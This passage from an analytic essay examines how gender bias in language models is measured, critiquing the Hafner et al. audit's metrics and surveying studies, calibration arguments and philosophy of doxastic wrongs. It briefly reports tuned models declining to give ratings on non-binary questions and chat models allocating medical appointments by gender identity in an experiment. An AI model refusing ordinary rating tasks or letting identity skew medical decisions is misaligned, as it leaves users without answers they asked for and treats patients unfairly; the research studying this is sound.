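| Strict | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Flexible | 97% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Even | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The folk-consistent baseline gives "a man" 100%. The equal-probability baseline gives each completion a third. For the self-identification baseline, suppose that a survey asked people with prostates to describe themselves, and that 98% said they were men, 1% women and 1% nonbinary. The strict model's distance from that baseline is

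|0.998 − 0.98| + |0.001 − 0.01| + |0.001 − 0.01| = 0.036

The other scores follow in the same way.

| Model | Folk-consistent | Self-identification | Equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | **0.004** | 0.036 | 1.33 |
| Flexible | 0.06 | **0.02** | 1.27 |
| Even | 1.20 | 1.16 | **0.13** |

The models are the same in every column, but a different one scores best against each baseline. The strict model scores better than the flexible one against the folk mapping but worse against the survey, and the equal-probability baseline exactly reverses the folk-consistent ranking.

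The choice of distance also matters, though less. With the survey as the baseline, the strict model's error is less than twice the flexible model's. If distance is measured by log-probability ratios for "a man" and "a woman", the target is log 98, about 4.6. The flexible model scores 4.2 and the strict model 6.9, so the strict model's error is more than five times the flexible model's. A designer who cares how nearly a model rules out rare cases has reason to prefer the ratio.

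Real measures can disagree just as sharply. Bommasani and Liang re-examined eight attempts to remove bias from word embeddings. All eight reduced bias on the measure they targeted, but seven increased it on Bommasani and Liang's own measure. The two also found that their measure tracked changes in American employment over the twentieth century, while the one from Bolukbasi and colleagues often did not. That is a serious fault for a historian of work, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to stop a search engine from ranking John above Mary.

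### Choosing the flattering baseline

If designers may choose a baseline, a company can run its model against all three and publish the best score. The developers of the strict, flexible and even models could each advertise first place. Stating a purpose doesn't prevent this, because a company can choose a purpose to fit after seeing the scores.

Supporters can ask a company to publish its purpose and baseline before it runs the test, and to release the raw probabilities so that others can score them differently. On Díaz-León's version of contextualism, critics can also object that the stated purpose doesn't match what people use the model for. For example, a firm that sells a model to hospitals would have trouble defending a baseline drawn from nineteenth-century novels.

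A compulsory baseline would not remove the temptation to manipulate scores either. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same fairness questions in 22 formats, varying only how the options looked and whether the model answered before or after explaining itself. They ran each format five times. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark about harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 averaged a DiffAware score of 0.14 in one format and 0.40 in another. In some other tests, changing the format reversed the direction of a model's apparent bias. The answer key stayed the same throughout, so a company could improve its score without changing the baseline. Announcing the method in advance is a remedy for manipulation of both the format and the baseline. Still, letting designers choose the baseline gives them one more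 thing to manipulate, and in the invented example that choice mattered more than anything Tang and colleagues varied.

A harder problem is that many models have no single purpose. The same chatbot writes clinic letters, analyses surveys and drafts novels. On the purpose-relative view, each use needs its own test, and Wang and colleagues advise against averaging their eight benchmarks because each rests on different values. Buyers and regulators who want one number will not get it, which they may find a nuisance, but an average of the three baselines above would not measure anything that any of the three camps cares about.

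### Whether refusing to choose favours the status quo

Supporters of the bias view worry instead that the folk mapping will remain in place by default if nobody declares it wrong. Models learn it from ordinary text, and researchers have reused word lists that contain it for years. Supporters therefore argue that staying neutral between an established practice and its critics helps the practice.

The purpose-relative view requires even a researcher who reuses an established word list to say why "uterus" belongs on it, which few have done. Jacobs and Wallach also hold that people should judge a measurement by its consequences, including what sort of world it helps to create, and should not use it where it would compromise values they want to uphold. A critic can therefore reject a baseline even if its designer has stated its purpose clearly.

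The remaining worry is about power. Building a benchmark takes money and time, so people who have both will see their purposes served first. Requiring everyone to state a purpose doesn't help a group that can't afford to build a benchmark.

Supporters of the baseline view can object that this approach is partial in the opposite direction, because saying that the right concept of "woman" depends on the purpose already rejects the claim that it means "adult human female" everywhere. Designers can avoid much of this dispute by describing what they measure more narrowly. Testing whether a model uses the title a patient asked for, or whether it knows which patients have a prostate, doesn't require deciding whether a patient is a woman. Narrower labels don't help when a test must use the word "woman", as in any test of how models complete the prostate sentence.

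### Where the three views part

Agreement on a purpose would still leave three questions open.

- **Can a true frequency be biased?** The flexible model nearly matches the invented survey. A supporter of the baseline view may see nothing left to correct, while a supporter of the bias view may object that a trans woman who uses the model still meets an assumption that she is a man. On the purpose-relative view, it matters whether the model is reporting a frequency or making a decision about her.
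- **Do models drop the default when told otherwise?** If a model expects "a man" after the prostate sentence but reliably uses "she" once the text makes clear that the person is a woman, the default does much less harm. If it goes back to "he", a defender can no longer describe the default as a reasonable guess in the absence of information.
- **Who sets the key?** Linguists, doctors, trans people, a sample of the public and the company that built the model might all write different answers for the same stated purpose.

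## The 2025 audit of sixteen models and what its scores show

Hafner and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to measure how strongly real models link bodies with gender words. They first posted their audit in December 2024 and presented it at a conference in Athens in June 2025. They tested 16 models that anyone can download: four versions of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, four of Llama and two from the French company Mistral. The smallest, T5-small, has 60.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, has 70.6 billion.

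### The sentences and the three ratios

The sentences about sex pair each of ten characteristics, five male and five female, with each of seven gender terms, which makes 70 sentences for each model. For example, "The person who has a prostate is" can end with "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" or "two-spirit". Genderqueer people identify outside the usual categories, genderfluid people have a gender that changes, and "two-spirit" is a term that some Indigenous North Americans use.

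Hafner and colleagues also tested whether a model recognises the rarer terms as words for people. They drew 50 random nouns of 9 to 13 letters and removed "bartender", "instructor" and "creationist", which refer to people. The median probability of the other 47, which include "windscreen" and "pepperoni", is the baseline. A gender term that falls below it is a less likely description of a person than a typical random noun.

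Each sentence in a second set has the form "The person who is nonbinary has ..." and ends with one of 110 health conditions, 40 mental and 70 physical. The researchers compare probabilities in three ways.

| Ratio | What it compares | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Folk–Subversive | The folk-consistent term with the other six, after the same words | The model favours the folk-consistent term |
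| Sex–Gender | One gender term after a female characteristic and after its male counterpart | The female characteristic makes the term more probable |
| Gender–Illness | One illness after a gender term and after "a man" | The model links the illness more with that term than with "a man" |

### What the models predicted

Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, the larger Mistral model, ranked the folk-consistent term first among the seven in all ten contexts. The largest GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models did so in most contexts. None of the 16 models ever ranked "transgender", "nonbinary" or any of the three other terms first.

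The audit's results show that "a man" usually scores higher than the six other terms, but this doesn't make it a likely continuation. The sentence could go on in thousands of other ways, such as "at risk of cancer", and the probability scales of the published charts run from about 10⁻² to 10⁻²³. In an article on the audit, Hafner writes that, according to language models, a person with testosterone is "most definitely 'a man'", which is a stronger claim than the results support.

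The Sex–Gender ratio gives the best evidence of a link between bodies and gender words. "A man" was mostly more probable after the male characteristic in a pair, and "a woman" after the female one. The pattern for "a man" was more consistent in larger models. In small models, the other five terms were often slightly more probable after the female characteristics, while larger models showed no consistent pattern. In Mixtral, for example, the terms for trans and nonbinary people were more probable after "estrogen" than after "testosterone".

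The Folk–Subversive ratio was positive for every model and ranged from 0.42 for T5-small to 3.22 for Mixtral. Its rank correlation with model size was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order by size and by score. However, the models also differ in ways other than size. The GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models were trained on text collected up to about 2019, while the Llama and Mistral models were trained on text up to about 2023 and come from different companies. Comparing models within a family avoids much of this problem, and in all five families the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

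Hafner and colleagues conclude in a summary on their laboratory's website that "model size amplifies bias". Someone who holds the baseline view could describe the same trend as larger models learning more about anatomy, and the correlation fits both descriptions equally well.

### The formula as printed

The paper defines the Folk–Subversive ratio of a model as

(1 / |G|) × Σ δ(g, s) × log P(g | s)

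The sum runs over every combination of a gender term g and a sex characteristic s. P(g | s) is the probability of g after the sentence about s, and |G| is the number of gender terms, which is seven. The factor δ is +1 if the combination is folk-consistent and −1 otherwise, so each characteristic adds one positive value and six negative ones to the sum.

This imbalance matters because logarithms of small probabilities are large negative numbers. Suppose a model gives all seven terms the same probability, e⁻¹⁰ or about 0.000045, in every context. It has no preference, so the score should be 0. In each context, the formula gives

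−10 − 6 × (−10) = 50

The total over ten contexts is 500, and dividing by seven gives about 71. If a model strongly disfavors the folk mapping, it might give the folk-consistent term a probability of e⁻²⁰ and each alternative e⁻¹⁰, making each alternative about 22,000 times as probable. The score would still be about 57, although the paper describes any value above zero as a sign of the folk understanding.

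The printed formula would give scores far above 3.22 with probabilities as small as those in the charts, so the researchers must have calculated something else. An obvious correction is to subtract the average of the six other logarithms instead of their sum, which would give 0 in the first example and −10 in the second.

The correction may not reproduce the published figures either. If the logarithms are natural, an average difference of 3.22 means the folk-consistent term is about 25 times as probable as the alternatives, or 1.4 factors of ten. Yet the chart scales for Mixtral cover at least eight factors of ten, and the model gave several alternatives very low probabilities. Comparing only "a man" with "a woman" could plausibly give 3.22, but that is a guess. The number of gender terms is also uncertain, because a caption gives 60 prompts from ten contexts and six terms, while the text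 lists seven terms, which would make 70 prompts.

The conference version by Hafner and colleagues has the same formula and caption, and they don't appear to have released code. Readers therefore can't tell what the 0.42 and 3.22 measure, or whether the correlation of 0.89 reflects a stronger link between bodies and gender words or only lower probabilities for rare terms. The problem doesn't affect the rankings of the seven terms or the two other ratios, which the paper defines correctly.

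Even a corrected score has a built-in baseline, which resembles the equal-probability baseline because the score is zero when the folk-consistent term is no more probable than the average alternative. A model that treated the folk mapping as a default with exceptions would also score above zero, so a positive score can't show that a model follows the mapping too rigidly. A supporter of the bias view still has to specify what score would be too high.

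### Rare words, long words and the noun floor

Word frequency distorts the Folk–Subversive ratio even when the formula is balanced. Imagine a model that pays no attention to sex characteristics. After all ten of them it gives "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 0.01 each, and each of the five other terms 10⁻⁸, because these are rare in its training text. The balanced score is the logarithm for the folk-consistent term minus the average for the other six:

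−4.6 − (−16.1) = 11.5

The model scores 11.5 even though it has learned no link between bodies and gender. Its Sex–Gender ratio, which cancels out the effect of rarity, is 0 for every term.

A researcher who wants one number for the link could subtract the Sex–Gender ratio for "a man" from the ratio for "a woman". In the earlier invented example, the ratio for "a woman" was 2.7. If the same model gives "a man" a probability of 0.20 after the prostate sentence and 0.03 after the uterus sentence, the ratio for "a man" is log 0.15, or −1.9, and subtracting it from 2.7 gives 4.6. If the model simply made "a man" more likely than "a woman" by the same factor after every sentence, that factor would cancel and the difference would be 0.

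The noun floor has the same weakness. In T5-3B, all five terms for trans and nonbinary people consistently fell below it, as did "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" in Mixtral. Hafner and colleagues suggest that T5-3B may not have learned that these terms refer to people. But a model can represent a word's meaning correctly and still assign it a low probability. "Two-spirit" is also likely to take more tokens than "windscreen", which tends to lower its probability. The 9-to-13-letter limit doesn't control for the number of tokens, and the paper mentions no further correction for length.

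Grammar complicates the comparison in the other direction. "The person who has a prostate is windscreen" lacks an article, so a competent model should give it a very low probability. "The person who has a prostate is genderqueer" is grammatical, which makes it more striking that "genderqueer" fell below the floor. Then again, a caption in the appendix describes the prompts as ending in "is a", not "is". With that wording, "a windscreen" would be grammatical and "a genderqueer" would be odd, and the comparison would favour the nouns. The main text and the chart labels use "is", so the caption is probably a slip, but the result depends on it. (The list of nouns also includes "overheard", which isn't a noun and fits the sentence well. Using the median keeps one such word from mattering much.)

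A fairer floor would use words that describe people and are about as rare and long as the gender terms, such as "ambidextrous" or "colour-blind". If a model ranked those below "windscreen" too, its low probability for "genderqueer" would not be evidence of anything specific to gender. Another test would compare the probability of "genderqueer" after the prostate sentence with its probability after "The person is", to see whether mentioning the prostate lowers it.

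### Terms that overlap and contexts that differ

The Folk–Subversive ratio treats the seven terms as mutually exclusive, although several can be true of one person. A trans man who takes testosterone is, by his own account, both a man and transgender. In the testosterone sentence, "a man" counts as folk-consistent and "transgender" as subversive, so two accurate descriptions of him move the score in opposite directions. A high probability for "a man" might reflect cases like his, but the metric can't detect this.

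The ten contexts also differ in how much they reveal about a person. "The person who is male is a man" is close to a definition for anyone who shares Byrne's view of the words. "The person who has testosterone is a man" rests on a weak inference on any view, because women also produce testosterone. A reader might take the second sentence to mean an unusually high level, since people don't normally mention a hormone that everyone has. A combined score for all ten contexts hides these differences. Separate results for "male", for organs and for hormones would let supporters of the baseline view accept some answers and criticise others.

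### Mental and physical illness

Rare words cause much less trouble in the illness sentences, because the Gender–Illness ratio compares the same illness after two different openings. For each model and each gender term other than "a man", the researchers tested whether the ratios differed between the 40 mental and 70 physical conditions. They report that models consistently linked trans and nonbinary terms more with mental illness than with physical illness. For "a woman", GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed the same pattern, but T5, Llama and Mistral models did not.

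Their charts mark which differences were statistically significant. The table counts the marks for the six terms, including "a woman".

| Family | Significant differences out of 6, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4, 6, 6, 6 |
| RoBERTa | 0, 6 |
| T5 | 1, 1, 4, 3 |
| Mistral | 4, 5 |
| Llama | 4, 5, 4, 2 |

This makes 61 of 96 comparisons, far more than chance would produce. The result is less uniform than "consistently" suggests, and it doesn't grow steadily with model size. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the audit, had the fewest significant differences in its family. The association with mental illness therefore seems separate from the link between organs and gender words, and a developer could reduce one without reducing the other.

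Using "a man" as the comparison leaves the cause of the association unclear. "A man" appears in every kind of writing, whereas "genderqueer" is a specialised adjective. If writers use it mostly when discussing identity and wellbeing, it could raise the probability of words about mental health without implying that genderqueer people are ill. Comparing "transgender" with "cisgender" would be a better test, because both words are used in such discussions. An association that comes from the topics of the training text could still harm a patient if a medical system relied on it, but it might need a different remedy.

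Some individual results show how hard the associations are to interpret. "Body dysmorphia" appeared eight times among the three conditions that each of the largest models linked most strongly with each term. People with this disorder are preoccupied with imagined or minor flaws in their appearance. Its name resembles "gender dysphoria", the diagnosis that some trans people receive, and a model may have learned the association from writers who confuse the two. In an example from Hafner, GPT-2 was more likely to assign "coronavirus" to a man than to a genderqueer person. GPT-2 learned from text up to 2017, so this can't reflect the pandemic.

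The division into mental and physical conditions also misses one well-known stereotype. In the smallest Llama model, "AIDS" was among the three conditions most strongly linked with "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". A critic of pathologising stereotypes would count this as one, but "HIV" and "AIDS" are on the audit's physical list, so the link makes the association with mental illness look weaker by comparison. However, the researchers wrote "AIDS" in lower case, and "has aids" could also begin a phrase about equipment. They didn't compare the associations with medical data, so some could partly reflect real differences in how common a condition is, though that wouldn't by itself make them harmless.

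### One wording for each test

Hafner and colleagues write that even small differences in probability are meaningful, because a model returns the same probabilities each time it receives the same text. But rewording the test sentences might still change the scores. The audit uses only one sentence pattern for sex and one for illness, so it can't show how much the scores depend on the wording.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested this kind of sensitivity in six open models tuned to follow instructions. They described people by physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it was phrased as an instruction. For example, one prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind", and its counterpart replaced "word"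 with "gendered pronoun".

They measured the change by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of pronoun shares and halving the total. If a model moved from 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" to 30%, 20% and 50%, the change would be

(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4

A score of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the two sets don't overlap at all. Most models averaged about 0.5 across both kinds of change, and about 0.6 when only the mention of gender varied. Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive. When the prompt looked like a test of gender bias, "they" usually became more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss also made minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies, and the measured bias often shifted or reversed.

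Some of these changes alter the task, so a model that answers differently when asked for a gendered pronoun rather than any word may simply be following the instruction. The findings still give reason for caution about small scores. If 0.42 is an average natural-log ratio, T5-small assigns the folk-consistent term only about 1.5 times the probability of the alternatives on average, and a new wording could plausibly reverse that. Mixtral's preference for the folk-consistent term in all ten contexts is less likely to be due to phrasing, although the contexts share one sentence pattern and so are not independent tests. Running the audit again with "Someone with a prostate is" and a dozen other variants would show how stable both results are.

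The audit's prompts contain no instructions and don't ask about gender, so they look less like a bias test than many benchmarks do, which is an advantage by this standard. Scoring probabilities may also be less likely to exaggerate bias than making a model choose. Gao and Kreiss found that forced choices tended to exaggerate it, as one would expect if a model with a 55% preference for one option picks that option nearly every time.

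### Newer models and chat models

The audit included no models tuned for chat, and even its newest models are now old. Hafner writes that developers' fixes to modern models "remain surface-level". The audit can't test this claim, because that would require comparing the same model before and after tuning. Hafner and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that tuning on human feedback could strengthen the folk mapping if the people who rate the answers believe in it.

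No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested chat models on the audit's sentences. Much recent work on gender deliberately excludes information about the body. In one experiment in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, for instance, models guessed whether a child who wrote certain phrases was a girl, a boy or nonbinary, without any information about the child's sex.

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, came closer to the audit's question. They collected 316 descriptions of appearance, such as "a chiseled jawline", and asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each one. People associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others. Sixteen models then answered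 the same question. This design avoids the problem of rare words, because "non-binary" appears in the question and the model only has to produce a number.

The models' ratings partly agreed with people's. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average correlation with the human ratings, at 0.67, while GPT-OSS-20B's was only 0.17. Models used the middle of the scale more than people did. Tuning open models to follow instructions generally brought their ratings closer to the human ones, but it didn't consistently improve how they ranked the descriptions. This slightly supports Hafner's claim about surface-level fixes, although a jawline is not a sex characteristic and a model can agree with people and still be biased.

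The refusals complicate any measure of erasure. Some tuned models responded that non-binary people can have any eye shape, and either gave no rating or gave the lowest one, "not likely at all". These refusals occurred mostly on the non-binary questions, and the untuned versions of the same models rarely refused. Wan and colleagues regard the imbalance as a fairness problem. But these responses separate gender from the body, as Hafner and colleagues demand, and a metric that records only the rating will count them as evidence of erasure. Human raters also gave non-binary people the lowest ratings on average, so a low rating could equally mean that a model has reproduced common human associations.

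*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor to the illness findings. It tested seven chat models in English and Spanish, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. In the first experiment, the models assigned positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender". The score adds the negative share of the words assigned to "transgender" to the positive share of those assigned to "cisgender", then subtracts 1. If both shares were 60%, the score would be 0.2. A model with no preference would score 0. Most scores were above 0, although the models showed no bias when the researchers asked them about it directly. The comparison word was "cisgender", so the positive scores can't come from contrasting a specialised term with an everyday phrase.

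In the second experiment, the models acted as appointment schedulers. For each of 100 pairs of invented patients, one cisgender and one transgender, they had to choose which patient got the only appointment. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed. Both OpenAI models and both Gemini models gave significantly more mental health appointments to the transgender patients, and more appointments for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Asking the models to explain their choices didn't correct the imbalance, and increased it for mental health. These results match the audit's finding on mental illness, and they come from models that ordinary people have used. They also show that the association with HIV, which the audit's two categories obscure, can influence a decision.

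For gynaecology, breast care and prostate examinations, most models favoured the cisgender patient. Hirsch and colleagues object that a trans man with a uterus needs gynaecological care as much as a woman does. But each profile gave the patient's sex assigned at birth and no surgical history, so a model could have chosen the cisgender patient on the assumption that the trans patient no longer had the relevant organ. Llama 3 70B rejected a transgender patient for an ultrasound scan on the similar grounds that gender-affirming care removed the need for it. The forced choice may also have turned slight preferences into large gaps, as Gao and Kreiss's results suggest.

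When the researchers gave both patients symptoms of equal urgency, the gaps shrank but didn't disappear. The models were therefore relying on identity partly because they had little other information. The audit can't detect this kind of effect because each of its sentences gives the model only one fact about the person.

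## Whether a statistically true association can be a bias

When a model has only one fact about a person, it can do little better than predict from frequencies. Defenders of the usual link between sex and gender therefore have an argument that seems to need no theory of what a man is. They can argue that most people with a prostate call themselves men, so a model that predicts "a man" after a mention of someone's prostate is accurate, and a metric that counts this prediction as bias penalises accuracy.

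The argument relies on calibration as its standard. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they give a 99% chance happen about 99% of the time. To check whether a model is calibrated on the prostate sentence, a researcher must know how people with prostates describe themselves.

### How many people with a prostate are men

Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* draws on more than 13,000 telephone interviews with American adults in 2025. It estimates that 9% of adults are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or otherwise not heterosexual, and that 12% of this group, or 1.1% of all adults, identify as transgender. The Advocate also gives the 1.1% figure. An earlier Gallup report put nonbinary people at about 1% of adults and found that roughly a third of them identify as transgender.

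Without that overlap, about 0.8% of adults are trans men or trans women. These figures don't cover organs, so the next step rests on assumptions. Suppose that half of all adults have a prostate, that half of the 0.8% are trans women who have one, and that nonbinary people also divide evenly. Then 1,000 people with a prostate include about 982 men, 8 women and 10 nonbinary people, and the man-to-woman log ratio that matches them is ln(982/8), or 4.8. Rounder figures of 990 men, 5 women and 5 nonbinary people give

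ln(990/5) = ln 198 ≈ 5.3

The exact count doesn't matter much on this scale, since doubling the number of women lowers the ratio by only about 0.7.

The poll is still only a rough guide. Gallup asks a single question that lists "transgender" beside "heterosexual", "gay" and "bisexual", so it mixes gender identity with sexual orientation, much like the hybrid questions Sullivan criticises. People can give more than one answer, but a trans woman who takes the question to be about attraction might say only "lesbian". Another 5% of respondents gave no answer, over four times the share who said they were transgender.

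Age makes a larger difference. Metro Weekly reports that in the same poll, 3% of adults under 30 identified as transgender, compared with 1.3% of those aged 30 to 49 and fewer than 0.5% of those over 50. If women made up the same shares of people with prostates, the matching ratio would be about 3.5 for the youngest group and at least 5.3 for the oldest. A calibrated model would therefore need to adjust its ratio to the age of the person the sentence describes.

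### When a more accurate model scores as more biased

Log loss is a standard measure of how well a model's probabilities fit the facts. For each person, a researcher takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that person uses, removes the minus sign, and then averages the results. A lower score means a better fit. Developers minimise the same quantity when they train a model to predict the next word. The table applies it to four invented models and the population of 990 men, 5 women and 5 nonbinary people.

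| Shares for "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary" | Man-to-woman log ratio | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| 99.98%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.09 |

Over the first three rows, the model becomes more accurate while its ratio moves further from 0. A metric that treats 0 as unbiased counts each improvement in accuracy as an increase in bias. This may partly explain why larger models scored higher in the 2025 audit, though the audit's score combines seven terms and is not directly comparable with 5.3.

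The last row shows that log loss also penalises a default that is too rigid. The model with a ratio of 9.2 does worse than the calibrated one because it is badly wrong about the ten people who aren't men.

In this argument, the five women also count as women because they describe themselves that way, which Byrne's definition doesn't allow. Defenders who appeal to identity surveys have accepted people's self-descriptions as the facts a model should match, at least for this test.

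### Everyone has testosterone

Two of the ten contexts in Hafner and colleagues' audit name hormones that women and men both produce. Read literally, "the person who has testosterone" could be practically any adult. About as many women as men fit that description, so the calibrated log ratio is close to 0. If 5.3 were right for each of the eight other contexts, a perfectly calibrated model would average about 4.2 over all ten. A model that averaged 5.3 by favouring the folk-consistent answer every time would be less accurate, even though it would look more consistent.

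If readers take the sentence to mean an unusually high level, the correct figure depends on how high that level is. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, and 90% of the men and 1% of the women exceed some level. The log ratio of men to women above that level is ln 90, or 4.5. At a lower cut-off that 99% of men and 20% of women exceed, it falls to 1.6. Hafner and colleagues' prompts don't specify a level, so no single figure is correct.

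The sentence could also mean that the person takes testosterone as a medicine. People who do so include trans men and men whose bodies make too little of the hormone. People who take estrogen include trans women and many women after menopause. A model that answers "a man" for testosterone and "a woman" for estrogen might be relying on any of these readings, some of which don't assume that gender follows from sex at birth. A designer could avoid this ambiguity by specifying a blood level or a prescription in the prompt, or by leaving the hormones out.

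### What writers leave unsaid

A language model learns how often people write things, which can differ greatly from how often they are true. A novelist will mention that a character has one leg but not that the others have two. Researchers call this reporting bias, and because of it a model can fit its training text perfectly and still be wrong about the population.

Among the same 1,000 people with prostates, writers might state the gender of only 1 in 100 of the men, because readers assume it, but of half the women, because it is unexpected. The text would then identify about 9.9 men for every 2.5 women, a log ratio of ln(9.9/2.5), or 1.4, although no writer has said anything false. A model trained on that text would seem to follow the folk mapping far less closely than the population figures warrant.

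Other habits raise the ratio. A leaflet that says "men should ask their doctor about prostate screening" treats everyone with a prostate as a man, and thousands of such leaflets would give a model hardly any examples of women with prostates. The wording of the audit's sentence also distorts the ratio. Writers who have only men in mind usually write "men". Many of those who choose "a person who has a prostate" probably want to include trans women, so the text that follows the phrase is an unusual sample.

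A ratio near 5.3 would therefore be weak evidence that a model has learned the population figure, since errors could cancel out. Asking the model directly for the share in a named survey, as a descriptive benchmark would, is a better test.

Gendered associations in text sometimes match the world closely. In an influential 2017 study of word embeddings in *Science*, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured how much closer the words for 50 occupations lay to female words than to male ones. They found a correlation of 0.90 between this measure and the share of women in each occupation in American labour statistics. They concluded that some associations in text accurately reflect the status quo, which made it harder to describe every gendered association as a mistake.

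A correlation of 0.90 shows that the words for occupations with more women are more feminine in the embedding, roughly in proportion. However, it doesn't show that the embedding is calibrated. The embedding could exaggerate every gap between occupations by the same factor, and the correlation would stay the same.

### Equal shares, population rates and ideals

The frequency argument favours a population-rate baseline, but some researchers prefer equal probability. The clearest statement of their reasons comes from a test of emotion recognition. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* gave six models 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, presenting each person once as a man and once as a woman, and asked which of 26 emotions the person felt. It defines an unbiased model as one that assigns each emotion equally often to men and women. The paper argues for this even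 split because there is no true distribution to use instead and because the split gives a clear and consistent measure across many categories. It describes the split as "a measurement framework rather than a claim about human emotional expression".

By that measure the models did well. Of the 155 comparisons between men and women that the researchers could calculate, four were statistically significant. Chance alone would be expected to produce seven or eight at the usual threshold.

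Neither reason applies easily to the prostate sentence. Surveys give at least an approximate distribution of how people with prostates describe themselves, so equal shares are not the only available reference. The prostate sentence also mentions an organ that is itself evidence about the answer, whereas the two descriptions in the emotion test are identical apart from gender and provide no other evidence for treating them differently.

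The equal-probability standard also depends on how many answers the designer lists. If the answers are "a man" and "a woman", each should get half under this standard. With the audit's seven terms, each should get a seventh, so the six terms other than "a man" should together get about 86%. Adding an eighth term would lower the target for "a man" even though nothing about people with prostates had changed.

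A population rate has a similar but milder weakness, because the designer must choose the population. Gallup's figures cover Americans in one year, so a hospital in another country or a clinic for students would need different figures.

The remaining option is to state an ideal and measure distance from that. A publisher of children's books may want the share of women among its fictional pilots to be higher than among real ones, so that girls can picture themselves in the job. In the talk *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, the philosopher Jessie Munton discusses laws that restrict gender stereotypes and asks whether misrepresenting such rates can ever be reasonable. Munton argues in the published article, *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), that it sometimes can. Beliefs that follow the evidence closely help people to know how the world is, but they may make it harder to know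 how it could be.

This reasoning could support a storytelling model that gives "a woman" 5% after the prostate sentence, ten times the rate in the rounded figures. It offers much less support for using 5% in a model that advises hospitals on how many patients to expect. An ideal is also harder to defend to people who don't share it, since no survey can show that 5% is the right number.

### Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone

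Supporters of the bias view can accept every figure so far and still argue that people owe one another more than accuracy. The philosopher Rima Basu defends this idea in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* with the case of Spencer, a waiter who expects black diners to tip less than white ones. He cites studies that found they do, on average. He bears them no ill will and hasn't picked his evidence to suit a prejudice, yet Basu thinks he wrongs the black diner at his table by expecting a poor tip.

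One reply is that Spencer does wrong only if he acts on the belief, for example by giving worse service. Basu answers with the example of a security guard who believes that a shopper stole the purse she is carrying. He dislikes his employer, so he lets her pass and treats her as he would anyone else. Basu thinks the guard has still wronged her, because people care what others believe about them. Another reply is that the fault lies in the habits of mind that led to the belief. Basu grants that these often matter but denies that they account for the whole wrong. On Basu's view, moral norms apply to beliefs as well as actions, and an unjust society can produce evidence that supports a belief that wrongs someone.

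Basu asks readers to assume that Spencer seems to commit a wrong, and offers no proof to those who don't share that reaction. Spencer's case is also only loosely comparable to the prostate sentence. In Basu's account, racial injustice helps to explain the statistics on tipping. Injustice doesn't obviously explain why most people with a prostate are men, although stigma may stop some trans women from telling a pollster that they are trans. Spencer also forms a belief about a particular diner, whereas the test sentence is about nobody in particular. The cases are more alike when a user mentions her prostate to a chatbot and the chatbot treats her as a man.

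In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs in themselves can wrong anyone ("doxastic" means concerning belief). They discuss a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine because a colleague spilled some on his sleeve. His partner concludes that he is drinking again, and he is hurt. On one account, which Basu developed with Mark Schroeder, the partner needs stronger evidence than usual before believing this because so much is at stake.

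Enoch and Spectre change the example so that the partner never quite believes he is drinking, but her confidence that he is rises from 10% to 80%. He would object in much the same way, yet it is hard to see why moral stakes should stop someone from adjusting their confidence to fit the evidence. They conclude that the account can't explain the intuition it was meant to explain. In their view, he is wronged by what accompanies the belief, such as her failing to ask him what happened, blaming him or treating him coldly.

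This objection matters for bias metrics because a model's probabilities resemble degrees of confidence more than settled beliefs. If Enoch and Spectre are right, giving "a man" a probability of 99% isn't morally wrong in itself, and a critic should look at what the system does with that probability. A system can keep an accurate probability and still act with care. Suppose a clinic can ask patients how to address them, which causes 1 unit of trouble per patient, while addressing someone wrongly causes 500. Guessing "Mr" for everyone with a prostate will be wrong for about 1% of them, causing an average of 5 units of trouble per patient, so the clinic should ask. A log-probability ratio doesn't measure whether a system would ask.

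Georgi Gardiner doubts that anyone like Spencer could exist. In the podcast episode *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (Journal Entries, 2020), Gardiner argues that racist beliefs never really fit the evidence, and that people who hold them ignore some of it or reason badly about statistics. Spencer, for instance, may have made a common statistical mistake, since a group's lower average is a poor basis for predicting one diner's tip. That criticism is weaker against the prostate sentence, where the figure is about 99%.

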